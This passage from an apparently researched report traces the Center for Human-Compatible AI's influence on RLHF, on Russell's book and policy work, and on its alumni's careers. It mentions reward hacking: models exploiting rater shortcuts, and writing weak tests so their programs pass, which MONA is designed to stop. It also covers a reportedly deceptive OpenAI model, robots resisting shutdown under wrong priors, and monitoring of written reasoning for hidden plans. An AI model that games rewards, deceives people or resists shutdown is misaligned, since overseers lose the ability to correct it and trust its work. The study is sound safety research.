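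OpenAI then applied the method to language. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues asked people to pick the best of four continuations of a text and used their choices to retrain GPT-2, an early language model. In 86 percent of comparisons, people preferred the writing of a model retrained on 5,000 choices to the original model's. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) used a similar procedure to train models to summarize Reddit posts.

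The next step was a model that would follow almost any kind of instruction. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained with about 40 contractors. The contractors first wrote good answers for the model to imitate, then ranked the model's own answers, and OpenAI used the rankings for RLHF. The contractors preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. A month later, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reported that Anthropic had also used RLHF to train an assistant.

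Neither the paper by Ziegler and colleagues nor the InstructGPT paper cites CIRL, the off-switch game or inverse reward design. The InstructGPT paper does cite the 2015 paper on corrigibility by Soares and colleagues, so OpenAI's team knew at least some of the theory about shutdown. The InstructGPT paper cites the 2017 paper and the work on summaries for its method.

OpenAI's researchers also ran into some of the failures that the center later analyzed. Ziegler and colleagues found that their summarizing models mostly copied whole sentences. Raters preferred these summaries to ones people had written, probably because copied sentences are easy to check for accuracy. The researchers saw that they had trained the models to do well under the shortcuts raters used. Five years later, Lang and colleagues mathematically analyzed the related problem of raters who see only part of what happened.

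Another failure closely resembled the faulty robot that Carey had imagined in 2017. In one of Ziegler and colleagues' experiments, a programming mistake reversed the sign of the reward. Raters had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low scores, so the model learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. They suggested letting any rater halt training, as a worker in a Toyota factory can stop the production line by pulling a cord. Their proposal is closer to the simple override that Carey wanted than to a machine that defers because it doubts itself.

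### What DeepMind borrowed

The clearest example of the center's influence is a DeepMind research plan, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). In it, Leike, Krueger and colleagues proposed training a reward function on a user's feedback while an agent learns from that function, and then having such agents help people judge the work of more capable ones. They cite CIRL, the off-switch game, inverse reward design and Milli and colleagues' paper on obedience.

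Leike and colleagues say that two insights in CIRL "also motivate our research direction". One is that a machine can pursue a reward function it cannot observe, which is useful when nobody can rate every step it takes. The other is that much of the difficulty lies in finding efficient ways for people to communicate what they want. They credit the first formal treatment of this line of work to a 2011 paper by Daniel Dewey rather than to CIRL. Dewey later assessed the center's grants for Open Philanthropy.

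They gave two reasons for not using CIRL itself. First, it replaces the problem of writing down the right reward function with that of writing down the right prior, an objection also raised in the dispute over the off switch. Second, CIRL assumes that the person knows her own reward function exactly, but people are usually unaware of many of their preferences. If users did know their reward functions, the efficient solution would often be to tell the machine at the start, leaving it nothing to learn. No one can prescribe how users should behave toward the machine, either.

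This plan connects CIRL to chatbots indirectly, mostly through shared aims. Leike later joined OpenAI and was one of the two leaders of the InstructGPT team. Ouyang and colleagues cite his plan for their general aim of training models to act as their users intend, but they took their method from the 2017 paper.

### Shared people

Pieter Abbeel, a Berkeley roboticist who co-wrote the CIRL paper, was also working at OpenAI in 2017. That year's RLHF paper cites five works he co-wrote, including the CIRL paper. Another of the five describes TRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm the RLHF team used to train its simulated robots. InstructGPT used PPO, a simpler successor to TRPO.

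Abbeel's algorithms were therefore a contribution from Berkeley to RLHF, but TRPO dates from 2015, a year before the center's launch, and does not deal with uncertainty about preferences. Christiano and colleagues do not list Abbeel as a co-author or thank him in their acknowledgments. He may still have talked to them about reward learning, which a bibliography would not show.

Other connections are looser. Ouyang and colleagues thank about twenty people at OpenAI, including Gillian Hadfield, for discussions that helped shape their research. Russell's 2023 progress report lists Hadfield as an affiliate of the center. It also mentions Nisan Stiennon, evidently the co-author of OpenAI's early papers on language, and David Krueger, who had worked on the DeepMind plan as an intern. If their links to the center began after those papers, the links are evidence that the companies' work influenced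 the center, not that the center influenced the companies.

### What the companies did about doubt

Russell's second principle, that the machine should be explicitly uncertain about what people want, is the most distinctive part of the center's theory and the part that the companies used least.

The 2017 paper makes a little use of doubt about the reward. Christiano and colleagues usually fitted three reward networks to different samples of the comparisons, and showed raters the clips on which the three disagreed most. They call this way of choosing clips a crude approximation, and on some tasks it made the results worse. The agent maximized the average of the three networks' outputs, and as the lava example showed, doubt does not make a machine cautious if it plans using averages.

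The DeepMind plan went further on paper. Leike and colleagues suggested that an agent could defer to the user, or act more cautiously, when it was very unsure of the reward. They added that in unfamiliar situations this would need better estimates of uncertainty than deep learning could provide. This is a practical reason for the companies' lack of interest. The off-switch theorem assumes a sensible probability distribution over rewards, and in 2018 no one knew how to get one from a large neural network.

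Ziegler and colleagues dealt with an unreliable reward function in another way, with the KL penalty for moving too far from the original model. For a text *y* written in response to a prompt *x*, the model earns

*R*(*x*, *y*) = *r*(*x*, *y*) − *b* log(π(*y*|*x*)/ρ(*y*|*x*))

where *r* is the learned reward, π and ρ are the probabilities that the new and original models give to the text, and *b* sets the size of the penalty. Suppose *b* is 0.1 and the new model is 100 times as likely as the old one to write a certain answer. The penalty is then 0.1 × log 100, or about 0.46 points, so the answer is worth favoring this strongly only if it scores well enough to make up for that.

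The penalty serves part of the purpose that uncertainty serves in inverse reward design. But it applies only during training, and it gives the finished model no incentive to ask the user questions.

A chatbot may still ask before it deletes a user's files, just as the vacuum robot asked about the papers. This is weak evidence that the company used the center's ideas, because raters may have preferred chatbots that ask, or the company may have written a rule that requires asking. The behavior could be traced to the center only if the company trained its models to weigh the value of acting now against the value of hearing the user's answer, or at least said that it took the rule from the center.

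### Is RLHF another fixed objective?

Russell's criticism of the standard model applies to RLHF to the extent that the reward function stops changing while the machine optimizes it. The 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues has some of the best early evidence for his view. When they collected all their comparisons at the beginning, the agents learned only part of the true reward and behaved strangely. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played extremely long rallies. The researchers concluded that people need to keep giving feedback throughout training.

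Ziegler and colleagues followed this advice but found it hard to carry out. The software was complicated, and bad raters could spoil the training before anyone noticed. They recommended that developers work in batches instead, freezing the reward function, training the model, and then collecting new ratings. Most of the comparisons for InstructGPT came from models that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues moved partway back toward continuous feedback by updating both the reward function and the assistant about once a week.

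In *Human-Compatible AI*, Gardels published Russell's reply to an essay about giving machines universal values. Russell called "putting in values" a mistake. He would rather have machines learn to predict what each person prefers, with billions of separate models if necessary.

InstructGPT was far from this. OpenAI fitted one reward function to its contractors' judgments and had only one contractor judge most comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had aligned the model to a specific group of people, and they proposed future models that could adapt to the preferences of different groups.

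However, the comparison with the standard model is inexact. A chess program uses its objective whenever it chooses a move, but a chatbot trained with basic RLHF no longer uses the reward function after training. It keeps the behavior that scored well, and may or may not pursue anything like the objective its developers had in mind. Russell's criticism therefore applies most clearly to what can go wrong in training, and less clearly to the finished chatbot.

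### Whether language models made the theory less relevant

When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wrote the CIRL paper, machines had to infer most preferences from behavior. A language model can read a request, and it has learned a great deal from its training text about what people usually want. Leike and colleagues had already pointed out that asking for coffee at 8 a.m. is much easier than making it at that time for several days and hoping the machine notices. The problem in CIRL's coffee example is therefore less pressing, but users still leave things out of their requests, and an assistant still has to decide when to ask.

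A more serious limitation is that the theory describes how a machine that aims to help should behave, but offers developers much less guidance on how to train one. In an assistance game, the robot aims to help the person because the rules of the game define its reward that way. Developers can't give a large neural network a goal simply by defining it. They have to train the network and then find out what it learned.

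The center's leaders drew the opposite conclusion from the rise of language models. In his 2023 report, Russell argued that proofs of safety matter more now because no one designed these networks in the traditional sense or knows the principles on which they work. To show that such networks can be brittle, he cited research in which the center and its collaborators beat superhuman Go programs with a simple strategy that would not fool a human player. This is a good argument for wanting guarantees, but it doesn't show that assistance games can provide them for a network whose workings no one understands.

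Some of the center's students had also turned to studying language models. The report lists a working paper that compares language models with humans at predicting the next word, and another on alignment "from a deep learning perspective".

### Russell's regret about the word "alignment"

In early October 2026, OpenAI scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed that it was deceptive and misaligned in other ways. "I think it's about time," Russell told The Information for its article *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*.

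InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the interview, reports that he first used the term "alignment" for this problem in 2014 and now regrets it. He thinks the term leads people to believe that the only solution is a machine that is perfectly aligned with them and knows exactly what they want, a goal he called unattainable. He also objected to the idea that developers can align a system once and then leave it to run.

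Russell gave the example of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for and turned his food and family to gold. A modern language model would probably interpret Midas's wish as excluding them. The tests on OpenAI's model suggest a different danger, since a model that deceives people may have correctly interpreted what they want.

Russell's remarks are less of a retreat than the headlines suggest, because his three principles already assume that machines will be unsure what people want. He regrets the word "alignment" because it suggests the opposite. The word has still spread much further than his alternative. DeepMind used it in the title of its 2018 plan, and the OpenAI team that built InstructGPT was called the Alignment team.

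In the same interview, Russell criticized a proposal by Anthropic's leaders to slow down AI development. He called instead for governments to require safety certificates before companies release their models, as they do for passenger aircraft. Under such a rule, companies could keep using RLHF if they could show that the resulting models were safe.

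## How far the book Human Compatible reached

By the time of that interview, Russell had spent seven years making his case against fixed objectives to a wide audience. He made it most fully in his book *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, which Viking published in October 2019, three years after the center launched.

In *Human Compatible*, Russell traces the argument back to a talk he gave in November 2013 to a mostly retired audience at an art museum in south London. He named five candidates for the biggest event in humanity's future, including extinction, a cure for aging and a visit from aliens. He picked superintelligent AI because it might prevent extinction and cure aging. Then he asked the audience to imagine aliens giving notice that they would arrive in thirty to fifty years. He said this would cause pandemonium, yet hardly anyone was preparing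 for AI. In a later version of the talk, he had humanity reply to the aliens with an out-of-office message.

Russell devotes the first three chapters to intelligence in people and machines, the next three to what could go wrong, and the last four to his alternative. He offers his three principles as guidance for developers, not as rules to program into a machine. He defines "preferences" to cover everything a person might care about, arbitrarily far into the future. He also requires the machine to give every logically possible preference some probability, however small.

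That requirement partly answers the objection that a robot with the wrong prior may resist shutdown, because a robot that rules nothing out can in principle discover its mistake. But it may discover it late. Suppose the robot's owner wants A, but the robot assigns that a probability of one in a billion and is otherwise sure that she wants B. If each piece of her feedback multiplies the odds of A by about seven, as a press of the off switch did in Jeon and colleagues' formula, the robot needs eleven pieces before it rates A as more likely than B.

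According to Russell's 2020 report, the book had two main goals. One was to raise public awareness of the risks without sensationalism. The other was to place AI safety at the center of the field's intellectual tradition and begin converting AI researchers to a new way of thinking.

### Readers and listeners

No sales figure for the book seems to be public, but the number of ratings on Goodreads, a website for readers, is a rough substitute. By July 2026, *Human Compatible* had 5,121 ratings there, averaging 4.0 out of five. Most readers of a book never rate it on Goodreads, so the count is useful mainly for comparing books.

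According to the 2020 report, eleven publications ran at least 19 reviews and excerpts of the book, including four in the *Financial Times* and three in the *Guardian*. The report also says the book won "best book" awards from four of these publications. "Award" may be too strong, since the Penguin paperback credits the *Guardian*'s praise to its "Books of the Year", a year-end selection. The book was longlisted, but not shortlisted, for the 2019 *Financial Times* and McKinsey business book award.

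Most reviewers liked the book, and several praised its dry humor. James McConnachie of *The Times* found it fascinating but "not quite the popular book that AI urgently needs", because the technical parts were too hard and the philosophical parts too easy.

Readers seem to have taken very different things from the book, judging by the first two reviews on Goodreads. One reviewer explains the second principle well, comparing a machine that works out what people want to a speech recognizer that works out what they said from a noisy recording. The other writes at length about surveillance, deepfakes, autonomous weapons and lost jobs, which Russell covers in his chapter on the misuse of AI. A reader like the second may come away worried about AI without having absorbed the center's proposal.

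The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *New Translations of Human Compatible* (2021) lists Turkish, Korean, Japanese and Ukrainian editions, and a Chinese edition came out at about the same time.

Open Philanthropy paid a publicity firm called Press Shop $17,000 to promote the book, less than a thousandth of what it gave for the center's work. Good Ventures' *Press Shop — Support for Human Compatible* dates the award to January 2020, three months after publication, so the money cannot explain the first wave of reviews unless it covered work already done.

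Russell's largest audience for these ideas probably came from radio. In 2021 he gave the BBC's Reith Lectures, an annual series that began in 1948 and has included Bertrand Russell, J. Robert Oppenheimer and Stephen Hawking. He was the first computer scientist the BBC chose. He gave four lectures, in London, Manchester, Edinburgh and Newcastle, which the BBC broadcast in December on Radio 4 and the World Service. Russell (2022), in *CHAI Progress Report*, put the audience "in the tens of millions". This is the center's own figure, and it doesn't show how many people heard a whole lecture.

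Russell's 2017 short film *Slaughterbots*, about swarms of small drones that hunt people, reached an even larger audience. It had over 75 million views according to the 2020 report, which attributes the number to Jaan Tallinn. The film argues for a ban on autonomous weapons and doesn't address the book's idea of machines that are unsure what people want.

Demand for Russell's views rose sharply after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Russell's 2023 report lists a selection of 37 interviews, articles and broadcasts from roughly the preceding year, 32 of them from the six months after the release. Many concern an open letter, which Russell signed, calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. The selection may favor recent items, but that can't fully explain such a large imbalance. Journalists had a new reason to call an expert on AI risk, and the book and the lectures had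 made Russell an obvious choice.

Penguin reissued *Human Compatible* in the UK in September 2023, with an afterword on developments since 2019 (Center for Human-Compatible AI, *Human Compatible has been Reissued in the UK in 2023*, 2023).

### Bostrom's and Christian's books

Two other books brought similar concerns to general readers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, two years before the center existed. The science writer Brian Christian published *The Alignment Problem* in October 2020. The counts below come from Goodreads in the summer of 2026.

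| Book | Published | Ratings | Average | Ratings per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence* | July 2014 | 21,628 | 3.9 | about 1,790 |
| *Human Compatible* | October 2019 | 5,121 | 4.0 | about 760 |
| *The Alignment Problem* | October 2020 | 5,353 | 4.3 | about 920 |

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* has four times as many ratings as Russell's *Human Compatible*, and more than twice as many per year. Its publisher advertises it as a *New York Times* bestseller on OUP India's page for the book. *Human Compatible* therefore reached a public that had already heard the warning about advanced AI. *Superintelligence* had also reached researchers early enough for the 2017 paper on RLHF to cite it.

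Russell had the authority of a leading AI researcher, which Bostrom lacked. One software engineer who reviewed *Superintelligence* on Goodreads suspected that Bostrom did not know much about building large software systems. That criticism would be harder to make of Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook. Russell also proposed a technical remedy, and the reader who compared it to speech recognition had doubts about it but thought it was better than the alternatives.

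The center deserves part of the credit for the success of *The Alignment Problem*. Christian has been an affiliate since early 2017 and regularly attended its seminars and workshops, and Russell and two of the center's students gave him detailed technical comments. He describes research at the center and elsewhere, as well as problems that were already hurting people, such as software that overestimated the risk that Black defendants would reoffend. Covering these problems gave readers who did not care about superintelligence a reason to pick up the book. It was a finalist for a *Los Angeles Times* book prize, and Christian won a science communication award from the US National Academies for it.

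Open Philanthropy also spent more on Christian's book, paying him $60,859 to promote it in the hope of interesting academics and others in alignment. That is over three and a half times what it spent on publicity for *Human Compatible*, and the two books have about the same number of ratings.

### Converting the field

Some prominent scientists welcomed Russell's book. Judea Pearl, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, wrote that it had made him "a convert to Russell's concerns". Two other Turing Award winners, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, endorsed it, as did the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Publishers seek endorsements from people they expect to be friendly, so these are weak evidence of what the average AI researcher thinks. Pearl's is the most informative because he says he changed his mind, but sharing Russell's concerns does not commit him to assistance games.

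Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at the center, helped spread the book's argument within the AI safety community by writing a special issue of his *Alignment Newsletter* about the book and the papers behind it. The newsletter had over 1,700 email subscribers in 2020. In the social sciences, UCLA's sociology department organized a day-long symposium on the book, and the American Political Science Association held a session on it at its 2020 meeting.

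Russell had a more lasting way to reach the field through his textbook with Norvig, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. They ended the first edition, in 1995, with a section called "What If We Do Succeed?", which mentioned good and bad outcomes but came to no firm conclusion. In the fourth edition, published in 2020, they no longer assume that a machine's objective is fixed and known. Their chapter on simple decisions covers unknown preferences and explains why a machine might defer to a person who can switch it off. Their chapter on decisions by several agents introduces assistance games with the paperclips and staples example.

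According to the 2020 report, the new edition includes most of the technical material from the center's main papers. That seems an overstatement, since the material takes up only a few sections of a 1,133-page book. Most of the other chapters still teach students how to pursue a supplied objective, because the alternative methods did not exist. In the same report, Russell listed search, game-playing, planning and reinforcement learning among the branches of AI that researchers still had to rebuild for uncertain objectives.

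Almost 1,500 universities in 135 countries use the textbook, according to the report, and a 2016 survey in *Nature* found it the most widely adopted of roughly 80,000 computer science textbooks. But that survey came four years before the fourth edition, and universities that use the book don't necessarily teach the new sections. Lecturers rarely cover all 1,100 pages in a semester, and those who assign the chapters on search and probability can skip assistance games without leaving a gap in the course.

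The clearest evidence that the material is taught comes from Berkeley, where Russell and his colleagues taught graduate courses on human-compatible AI in 2016, the safety and control of general AI in 2018, and the foundations of beneficial AI in 2020. The courses brought people into the research, including Fernández Fisac, who led the kitchen study and first became interested in the center's work through the 2016 course. It is much less clear whether lecturers with no connection to the center teach the material.

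So the second goal remains mostly unmet. Many more AI researchers take the risks seriously now than in 2019, partly because AI has progressed, but few build machines on Russell's principles. Russell anticipated this in 2020, when he wrote that the field was unlikely to abandon the standard model until someone produced convincing evidence that the new model could replace it in practice. A book could not supply that evidence, but AssistanceZero, the house-building assistant, was a first step toward it six years after the book came out.

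### What governments did with the advice

Russell has had unusual access to governments. Between January and May 2023, he attended a meeting on AI at 10 Downing Street, spoke with the staff of three US senators, including Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, and gave evidence on autonomous weapons to a House of Lords committee. The 2023 report claims that his involvement was "instrumental" in getting recommender systems classed as high-risk in the European Union's AI Act. High-risk systems must meet the law's strictest requirements short of a ban.

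The center's claim had a basis at the time. In May 2023, the month of the report, two committees of the European Parliament approved a draft that listed the recommender systems of very large social media platforms as high-risk, and the full Parliament adopted it in June. Russell had spoken several times with members of the Parliament and with the European Commission's negotiators. Whatever Russell's part in the draft, the category was removed during negotiations with national governments. The final law of 2024 lists high-risk uses in areas such as education, employment and policing, but not social media recommendations. The EU deals with those mainly through the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create.

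The report also overstates a success in the United States. Jonathan Stray, a senior scientist at the center, co-wrote a brief for a Supreme Court case about whether platforms are legally responsible for what their algorithms recommend. The brief argued that liability should depend on whether a platform contributed to harm, not on the type of algorithm. It came up in oral argument, which is an achievement for a small research center. According to the report, the Court "ultimately agreed" that making platforms liable for their users' speech was the wrong way to regulate them. But the Court declined to rule on the law that shields platforms from such claims, and disposed of the case on other grounds.

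A better example of Russell's influence may be a change in how the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, defines AI. Its 2019 definition described an AI system as one that works toward "human-defined objectives", which is close to the standard model. Russell co-chaired an OECD expert group on the future of AI and met OECD officials several times from January 2023 to discuss revising the definition. The new version, adopted in November 2023, refers instead to "explicit or implicit objectives", and the EU used almost the same words in the AI Act. The change is consistent with Russell having influenced the officials, but many other experts took part, and the rise of language models gave them their own reasons to drop the old wording.

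In July 2023 Russell testified before a US Senate subcommittee, alongside Bengio and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. He proposed that people have a right to know whether they are dealing with a machine, and that no algorithm be able to decide to kill a person. He also called for a kill switch for systems that copy themselves or break into other computers, and for taking rule-breaking systems off the market. Congress has not enacted these proposals.

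None of them requires a machine to be uncertain about human preferences, and the kill switch is closer to the simple override that Carey recommended than to the off-switch theorem. Russell's policy work has therefore served the first of the book's goals much more than the second.

Russell has since helped found the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which gives him a platform for policy work that does not depend on Berkeley. It held its first conference at the OECD's headquarters in Paris in February 2025, just before governments met in the city for a summit on AI. The second was at UNESCO's headquarters, also in Paris, a year later.

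### Would a superintelligent machine know better?

Two of the book's earliest critics doubted that the problem was real. David Leslie, an ethicist at the Alan Turing Institute in London, reviewed the book for *Nature* and was not convinced that a "second intelligent species" would ever arrive. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argued in her own book, published that month, that people overestimate what AI can do. In a *New York Times* essay, she doubted that a machine could surpass the generality of human intelligence while keeping "the speed, precision, and programmability of a computer".

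Russell argues that research on controlling superintelligence should start early because nobody knows how long it will take to build or to learn to control, so his case does not depend on a date. Progress since 2019 has weakened the doubt that AI can be general, since language models can now work on almost any subject. Mitchell was partly right that machines would lose something by becoming general, because these models are less precise than ordinary software and much harder to program. But that helps Russell's argument more than hers, since he worries about machines that are both very capable and hard to program.

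Both critics also objected that Russell's imagined machines are too stupid to count as intelligent. In one of his examples, a machine assigned to make the oceans less acidic uses up the atmosphere's oxygen and suffocates everyone. Leslie struggled to see any intelligence in this. Mitchell thought that general intelligence could not exist without common sense, values and social judgment, which would restrain such a machine. She and Russell later debated the danger on the *Munk Debates* podcast.

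This objection confuses knowing what people value with acting on it. A con artist, for example, understands the victim's hopes very well. Williams and colleagues' chatbot needed some social judgment to pick out vulnerable users, and that judgment made it more harmful. Mitchell and Leslie have a better case against the literal-minded machine in the ocean example, because a modern language model would probably not misread that request or Midas's wish.

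### Are preferences the right target?

Other critics accept that AI needs to serve people but deny that it should do so by satisfying their preferences. Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and two colleagues made this case most thoroughly in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). Carroll was himself a doctoral student at the center and had led the Overcooked study.

They first object to the mathematics of assistance games, which assumes that a single reward function can rank everything a person might want. Suppose a woman is choosing between a job as a nurse and a job as a musician and can't say that either is better. If the two jobs had equal scores, an extra $100 a year for the nurse would settle the matter. For most people it wouldn't, so the scores aren't equal, but neither job scores higher. No reward function can therefore describe her preferences. A robot that tries to fit one anyway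 will treat her indecision as a mistake or as noise, and may end up deciding for her.

Their second objection is that preferences leave out reasons. People usually want things because they value something else, such as fairness or friendship, and they revise what they want when they think about it. A machine that records only choices misses these reasons, which would help it in a new situation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should follow standards suited to their role, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on. A good teacher, for instance, does not simply give students what they prefer.

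Serving more than one person adds to the difficulty. As the first Goodreads reviewer points out, a robot that considers only its owner's interests might steal for her if it would not be caught. But if it gives everyone's interests equal weight, it may leave for Somalia, where people need it more, and nobody will buy it. A standard could simply require household robots to work for their owners and not steal.

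Russell can answer part of this. He defines preferences broadly enough to include a person's concern for fairness and for other people, and he wrote in 2020 that Kantian principles might emerge from a careful theory of preferences. He also acknowledged that the first version of his model treats preferences as stable. But the broad definition does not help with the nurse and the musician, because there the person has no ranking for the machine to discover.

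The proposal to use roles also has a gap, because a written standard can omit something important just as a written reward function can. A machine that follows such a standard will meet cases its writers did not foresee, and it will still need a reason to stop and ask. Russell's second principle would be useful there even if the machine were uncertain about what its role requires instead of what its owner prefers.

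## Where the doctoral students, postdocs and faculty went

Carroll was still a doctoral student at the center when he helped write the case against preferences, so students there were evidently free to reject much of its theory. The center also has influence through its students' later careers, and this influence is the closest to what Open Philanthropy intended. A graduate who leads a safety team at an AI company helps build the field that Open Philanthropy wanted, even if the team doesn't use assistance games.

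### Twenty former students

CHAI's people page lists 16 former doctoral students, 15 under "Alumni" and one, Scott Emmons, under "Affiliates". The table below adds four more. The center still lists Niklas Lauffer and Hanlin Zhu as students, but BAIR (2026), a showcase of the Berkeley AI lab's graduating class, gives their new jobs. *CHAI Progress Report May 2022* (Russell, 2023) names Andrea Bajcsy and Paria Rashidinejad as recent graduates, but neither appears among the alumni on the people page.

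| Name | Started | First post, if different | Latest post on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rohin Shah | 2014 | Google DeepMind, research scientist | Google DeepMind, head of AGI safety and alignment |
| Michael Dennis | 2016 | | Google DeepMind |
| Scott Emmons | – | | Google DeepMind |
| Niklas Lauffer | 2021 | | Google DeepMind |
| Sam Toyer | 2018 | | OpenAI, model safety team |
| Olivia Watkins | 2019 | | OpenAI |
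| Hanlin Zhu | 2021 | | OpenAI |
| Adam Gleave | 2017 | | FAR.AI, co-founder and chief executive |
| Vael Gates | 2016 | Stanford, postdoc | FAR.AI, head of community |
| Dan Hendrycks | 2018 | | Center for AI Safety, director |
| Lawrence Chan | – | Redwood Research | METR |
| Daniel Filan | – | | MATS, research manager |
| Dorsa Sadigh | 2012 | | Stanford, assistant professor |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | 2013 | | MIT, assistant professor |
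| Jaime Fernández Fisac | 2013 | Waymo, research scientist | Princeton, assistant professor |
| Andrea Bajcsy | – | | Carnegie Mellon, professor |
| Paria Rashidinejad | – | | Berkeley, postdoc |
| Smitha Milli | 2017 | Postdoc | Meta, research scientist |
| Thomas Krendl Gilbert | 2015 | Cornell Tech, postdoc | Hortus AI, chief executive |
| Thanard Kurutach | 2016 | | Cruise, research scientist |

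Sources from 2026 confirm the positions of Shah, Gleave, Lauffer and Zhu. The other entries rely on the center's own records, which are partly out of date. Kurutach's employer, the robotaxi company Cruise, lost its funding from General Motors in December 2024 and no longer operates as a separate business. The biographies of Filan and Chan still describe them as doctoral students. The records also conflict on when Fernández Fisac started at Princeton. CHAI announced that he had started in the summer of 2020, while Russell (2022), in *CHAI 2022 Progress Report*, gives July 2021.

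The record will probably grow, since the people page lists 20 current doctoral students and seven, including Carroll, Laidlaw and Rachel Freedman, started in 2020 or earlier. Some of the seven have probably left by now. None of the seven is in BAIR's class of 2026, and neither are Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein, who started in 2022.

### Who counts as a graduate of the center

The center awards no degrees, so which of these people it trained is a matter of judgment. Sadigh is a doubtful case because she finished only a year after the center launched, and her advisers, Shankar Sastry and Sanjit Seshia, are not on its faculty. Hendrycks arrived later, but his advisers were Dawn Song and Jacob Steinhardt, whom the center lists only as affiliates. Watkins had one adviser from the center, Pieter Abbeel, and one from outside it, Trevor Darrell.

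The totals change with the definition:

| Who counts | People | Google DeepMind or OpenAI | Safety organizations | Universities | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 16 on the people page | 16 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| All 20 in the table | 20 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| The 16 without Sadigh and Hendrycks | 14 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| The 16 without the five who started before 2016 | 11 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 2 |

About a third of the graduates work at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, however graduates are defined. The number of professors varies much more with the definition. All three professors on the people page, Sadigh, Hadfield-Menell and Fernández Fisac, began their doctorates before the center existed, as did Shah, which affects how much credit the center deserves.

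The share working on safety may be overstated, because the center has more reason to track graduates who stayed in the field than those who took ordinary jobs. The alumni list is also incomplete, since it omits Bajcsy. An employer's name is a poor guide to what someone does there. CHAI's page lists Toyer on OpenAI's model safety team but gives no team for Watkins. Zhu studied how language models reason, and may now be making OpenAI's models more capable rather than safer.

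### Postdocs and staff

The alumni list includes three postdocs. Karthika Mohan, who had studied causal inference under Judea Pearl, spent four years at the center and became an assistant professor at Oregon State University. Erdem Biyik stayed about a year and now has a similar post at the University of Southern California. Alex Turner, a former intern who returned as a research fellow, went to Google DeepMind.

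Russell's 2022 report appears to mix the two groups. It says six students completed their doctorates and took jobs at DeepMind, MIT, Cornell Tech, Stanford, Oregon State and Cruise. But Mohan, who went to Oregon State, already had a doctorate from UCLA.

The center's former staff have gone to a wider range of places. Rosie Campbell, once its assistant director, went to OpenAI and now runs Eleos AI Research, which studies whether AI systems could have interests. Cody Wild, a research engineer, moved to Google. Caroline Jeanmaire, who managed the center's partnerships, began a doctorate in public policy at Oxford.

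### Shah's team at Google DeepMind

Shah started his doctorate in program synthesis, the automatic writing of software. He joined the center in his fourth year, after becoming convinced that safe AI was important. He now leads the AGI Safety and Alignment Team, which Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, call the main group at Google DeepMind working directly on technical approaches to existential risk. ("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can.)

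Much of the recent work by Shah's team concerns the reasoning that language models write down before they answer. The team argued that this text is informative on hard problems, although many researchers used to dismiss it as a poor guide to what a model was doing. They reasoned that a model can do only a limited amount of reasoning without the text, because information inside a standard language model passes through a fixed number of layers and cannot go back. To use the result of a long calculation in a further one, the model has to write something down and read it again. A model that needed many such steps to plan a theft would therefore leave some trace of the plan in its text, and a monitor could look for it.

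Shah and Farquhar believe their work helped persuade the industry to keep AI models' reasoning readable. They also say Google was the first company to include a section on misalignment in its safety framework, the document that sets out which precautions to take for which dangerous abilities. The team helped install probes in Gemini, Google's main AI model. These small programs check the model's internal activity for signs of misuse. This is all the team's own account of its success, though the probes and the framework are concrete products.

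The closest connection to the center's research is a training method called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, or MONA, which is meant to prevent some kinds of reward hacking. Suppose a model has to write tests for a program and then write the program, and earns 10 points if the program passes. The program passes rigorous tests 40 percent of the time, for an average of 4 points, but it always passes weak tests, for an average of 10. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the first step credit for what happens later, so the model learns to write weak tests.

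Under MONA, an overseer scores the tests as soon as the model has written them, based on how useful she expects them to be. The 10 points for the program don't count toward the first step. The model therefore has no reason to prepare a cheat in one step that earns points in a later one, even if the overseer would have missed the finished cheat. But the model also doesn't learn brilliant plans whose value the overseer can't see in advance. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice charity, Shah accepted this loss because a brilliant idea and a clever cheat can look the same to the person judging them.

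Like the center's work, MONA addresses the problem of proxy rewards, but it does not make the model uncertain about what people want. Shah and Farquhar's summary does not include assistance games among its seven areas of research. The team has also moved away from long-range theory. It used to avoid Gemini's day-to-day problems because it considered them poor analogies for future dangers, but it now thinks today's models resemble the ones that will soon speed up AI research. Shah told 80,000 Hours that he increasingly needs people who will get obvious improvements into the product, rather than those who want to find the ideal method and write a paper about it.

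### Organizations that graduates founded or lead

Gleave founded FAR.AI in July 2022, before he had finished his doctorate. By the end of 2023 it had 12 full-time staff and had produced 13 papers, according to *What's New at FAR.AI* (2023). It had also opened a shared office where 40 people worked on AI safety, most of whom must have come from other organizations. *Meet the people behind FAR.AI* still lists Gleave as chief executive. According to *Adam Gleave*, a profile by Schmidt Sciences, which funds FAR.AI, he is also on the boards of the Safe AI Forum, the London Initiative for Safe AI and METR, which measures what AI models can do and employs Chan.

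FAR.AI does some of what Open Philanthropy had hoped the center would do for the field, without a university's limits on hiring and spending.

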